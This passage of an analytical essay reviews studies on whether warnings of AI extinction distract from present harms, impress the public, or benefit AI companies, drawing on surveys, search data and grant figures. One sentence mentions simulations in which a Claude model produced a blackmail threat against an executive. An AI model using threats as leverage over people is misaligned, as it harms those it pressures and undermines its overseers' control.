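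Ratings are also a lenient test, because a person can rate every danger higher at once, while a ranking would force people to choose. The first two studies did ask for rankings, but the article's main text reports only ratings. Participants also saw just five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from following the news for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

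### Agendas, grants and experts

Many critics are complaining about what institutions do with a limited number of meetings, grants and expert advisers, and wouldn't expect a reader's worries to change. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors of *Nature* objected in 2023 that talk of doom lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes other people. Price cites a Washington Post article from the same period about elite universities, in which critics accused people worried about AI of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

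Other scholars ask whose problems get attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk but are ignorant of "actual suffering" elsewhere. It gives political misinformation in Kenya as one example of a more pressing problem. *WHO and artificial intelligence* argues that academics and the public mostly discuss "strong" stories about AI, such as those about superintelligence and extinction, rather than "weak" ones that describe a specific application.

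Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't test these complaints. A civil servant might care about biased hiring software as much as ever and still spend the year preparing a summit on superintelligence. Something like this happened with Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers had said that national governments and existing international bodies could deal better with present harms.

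Erich Grunewald, whose 2023 analysis Swoboda and colleagues rely on, counted the summit as some evidence for the critics, but most of his other evidence went against them. He estimated how Google searches for various topics changed with searches about extinction from AI, after allowing for general interest in AI. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. But when searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.

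Searches about copyright, which was at stake in the European vote that Olson mentioned, fell by 0.3 standard deviations. But copyright searches increased overall during the period, and Grunewald admits that his model probably leaves out other causes. He works on AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about extinction.

Grunewald also looked at grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, $1 million for three years. In August 2023 it gave the institute $1.1 million for two years, which raised the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. So funding for this work was not shrinking, although foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and the August grant may have been under discussion before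 the spring's warnings. The figures don't show whether funding for research on extinction grew faster.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracks Google searches up to August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even around the two open statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the end of the period, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. On this evidence, extinction drew too little public attention to distract much from other issues, and a present harm did more to interest people in regulation than either statement did. But searches don't measure what officials or foundations do, and the data end a year before Jacob Coxon's posts.

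A better test of the institutional claim would take countries or committees that heard many extinction warnings and similar ones that heard few, and compare how they divided their time and money. Grunewald's figures are a start, but they come from the first year of the dispute and a handful of funders.

### Does fear make AI look powerful?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closest to testing this. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. To check that reading could change anyone's mind in a single session, they also gave 97 Americans with no background in computing several pages of alarming material. It came from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in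 which its Claude model produced a blackmail threat against an executive.

After participants read the warnings, their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where higher is more favourable. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI and became slightly more positive on both questions, so the drops weren't just a result of answering twice.

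The frightened readers showed no sign of thinking AI more capable than before. They answered six questions about whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company, and whether people would want it to. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 both before and after reading. Hou and colleagues calculate that this result was about seven times as likely if the texts had no effect as if they had one. Among those with an opinion, the share who expected AI to manage medical treatment as well as a human doctor within 10 to 20 years went from 35 per cent before reading to 31 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance.

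This counts against the idea that fear impresses the public, but the group was small and the score mixes ability with preference. Someone can believe that an AI doctor would be excellent and still not want one. The fall in confidence in testing also counts against the legitimation claim, at least among ordinary readers, because companies such as Anthropic offer testing as part of the answer to the danger.

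Hou and colleagues' main experiment is relevant to Bender's argument that describing software as if it acted by itself makes it sound clever. They wrote two versions of the same articles. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. When they combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They acknowledge that years of such language might have an effect that a single session doesn't.

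*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older experiment on a nationally representative sample, also suggests that alarm is a poor way to promote AI. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, though the comparison can't show whether hope raised support or fear lowered it. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) used a sample of 2,142 Americans to test the influence of good news about AI's environmental effects. The good news made people more willing to subsidize AI adoption and less willing to regulate AI, both results a company would want from advertising.

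### Students and risky applications

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, nearly all of them students and most of them studying computing or data science at one American university. Each person read ten short descriptions of AI applications and rated, from 1 to 5, how risky each seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it.

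| Application | Perceived risk | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that respond to threats automatically | 3.45 | 2.95 |
| Personalized news feed | 3.29 | 3.17 |
| Medical diagnosis | 3.17 | 3.28 |
| Smart-home assistant | 3.14 | 3.44 |
| Matching applicants to jobs | 3.10 | 3.31 |
| Financial advice | 3.07 | 3.22 |
| Public surveillance | 2.90 | 3.42 |
| Factory automation | 2.82 | 3.55 |
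| Learning platform that adapts to the pupil | 2.43 | 3.86 |
| Assistant for daily tasks | 2.38 | 3.83 |

The riskier an application seemed, the less the students wanted it. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. This seems at first to be strong evidence that fear puts customers off.

This is weak evidence about warnings, because nobody warned the students. The applications also differ in many ways besides risk. A student might reject an armed drone because they have no use for one, and like a learning platform because they study every day. Similarly, people probably think motorcycles are more dangerous than buses, and fewer of them want to ride one, but we can't infer from that how a safety campaign would affect motorcycle sales.

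Comparing students instead of applications gives the opposite pattern. When Yu and colleagues named a risk outright, such as bias or job losses, students in computing and data science expressed more concern than the others. They were also more willing to adopt AI. People who choose to study AI are likely to know more about its risks and to like it more, without either causing the other, so this doesn't prove that fear creates enthusiasm, as a critic might claim. The questions also didn't cover extinction.

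### Persuasion without a purchase

Warnings can persuade people that the danger is real. *Paper Summary* describes an early study of 500 Americans and Dutch people who were shown news items or videos. Depending on the item, 26 to 64 per cent of viewers thought extinction from AI was more likely than they had before. The study counted any increase, however small, so some of these changes may have been due to chance.

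*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a longer attempt at persuasion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after the event.

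Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

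Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The share of all respondents who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent. In a 2023 poll of American voters the figure was 70 per cent, so the people who chose to attend a lecture with that title were already unusually worried. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares had an interest in the result because he co-wrote both the book and the study.

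Kestin and Soares's survey shows that a good speaker can make people more afraid and more inclined to call the danger a public priority. They didn't ask whether anyone now wanted to use AI, buy shares in an AI company or work for one. Testing Becker's charge that such speakers are useful idiots would require a later survey of what the audience did.

Fear doesn't always lead people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs came first, followed by children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Most of the researchers work for organizations that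 take extinction seriously and want the public to demand rules, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

A critic could use this finding to argue that a company that wanted to sound concerned without provoking a campaign against itself would choose the theme least likely to make people sign a petition. Surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite show a similar gap between worry and priorities. About 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

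To profit the industry, warnings would have to leave people impressed by AI, but nothing in these surveys suggests that the worried majority was impressed. Only 31 per cent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42 per cent thought its developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. The message test compared six themes against each other, so it can't show how many people a warning of extinction would sway if they heard no other message. It also took place before the alarm of September 2026.

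### An experiment nobody seems to have run

The investment claim depends more on how investors, managers and customers respond to extinction warnings than on how the public does. No published experiment appears to have exposed these groups to such warnings and then measured how capable they thought AI was or how much they would spend on it. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their second study how powerful they thought AI was, but the main text of their article doesn't report the answers. They have published their data, so other researchers could check.

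The evidence so far is mostly opinion. Analysts quoted in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) disagreed about whether the alarm helps AI companies, and one said that investors don't ask whether a company will end civilization. The article does suggest how fear could sell AI even to people who dislike it: if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves against other people's AI. This is more plausible for warnings about hacking than for warnings about extinction, because a company can buy protection against hackers.

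Researchers could test the idea by giving managers one of three texts. The first would describe a very capable future AI and warn that it might kill everyone, the second would describe the same AI without the warning, and the third would be about something else. The managers would then estimate what AI will be able to do and divide up an imaginary budget. The second text is needed because an extinction warning also claims that AI will be powerful. If the first two groups spent the same amount on AI, and more than the third, the description of AI's power would account for the increase and the warning would add nothing. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 managers per group, roughly four times as many people as read Hou and colleagues' alarming texts.

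There may already be a cheaper way to test how warnings affect the public. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024) describes an automated survey that asks American adults every day whether they support further development of AI, and publishes the individual answers. If the survey was still running in September 2026, anyone could compare answers from the days before and after Coxon's posts, much as economists do with share prices.
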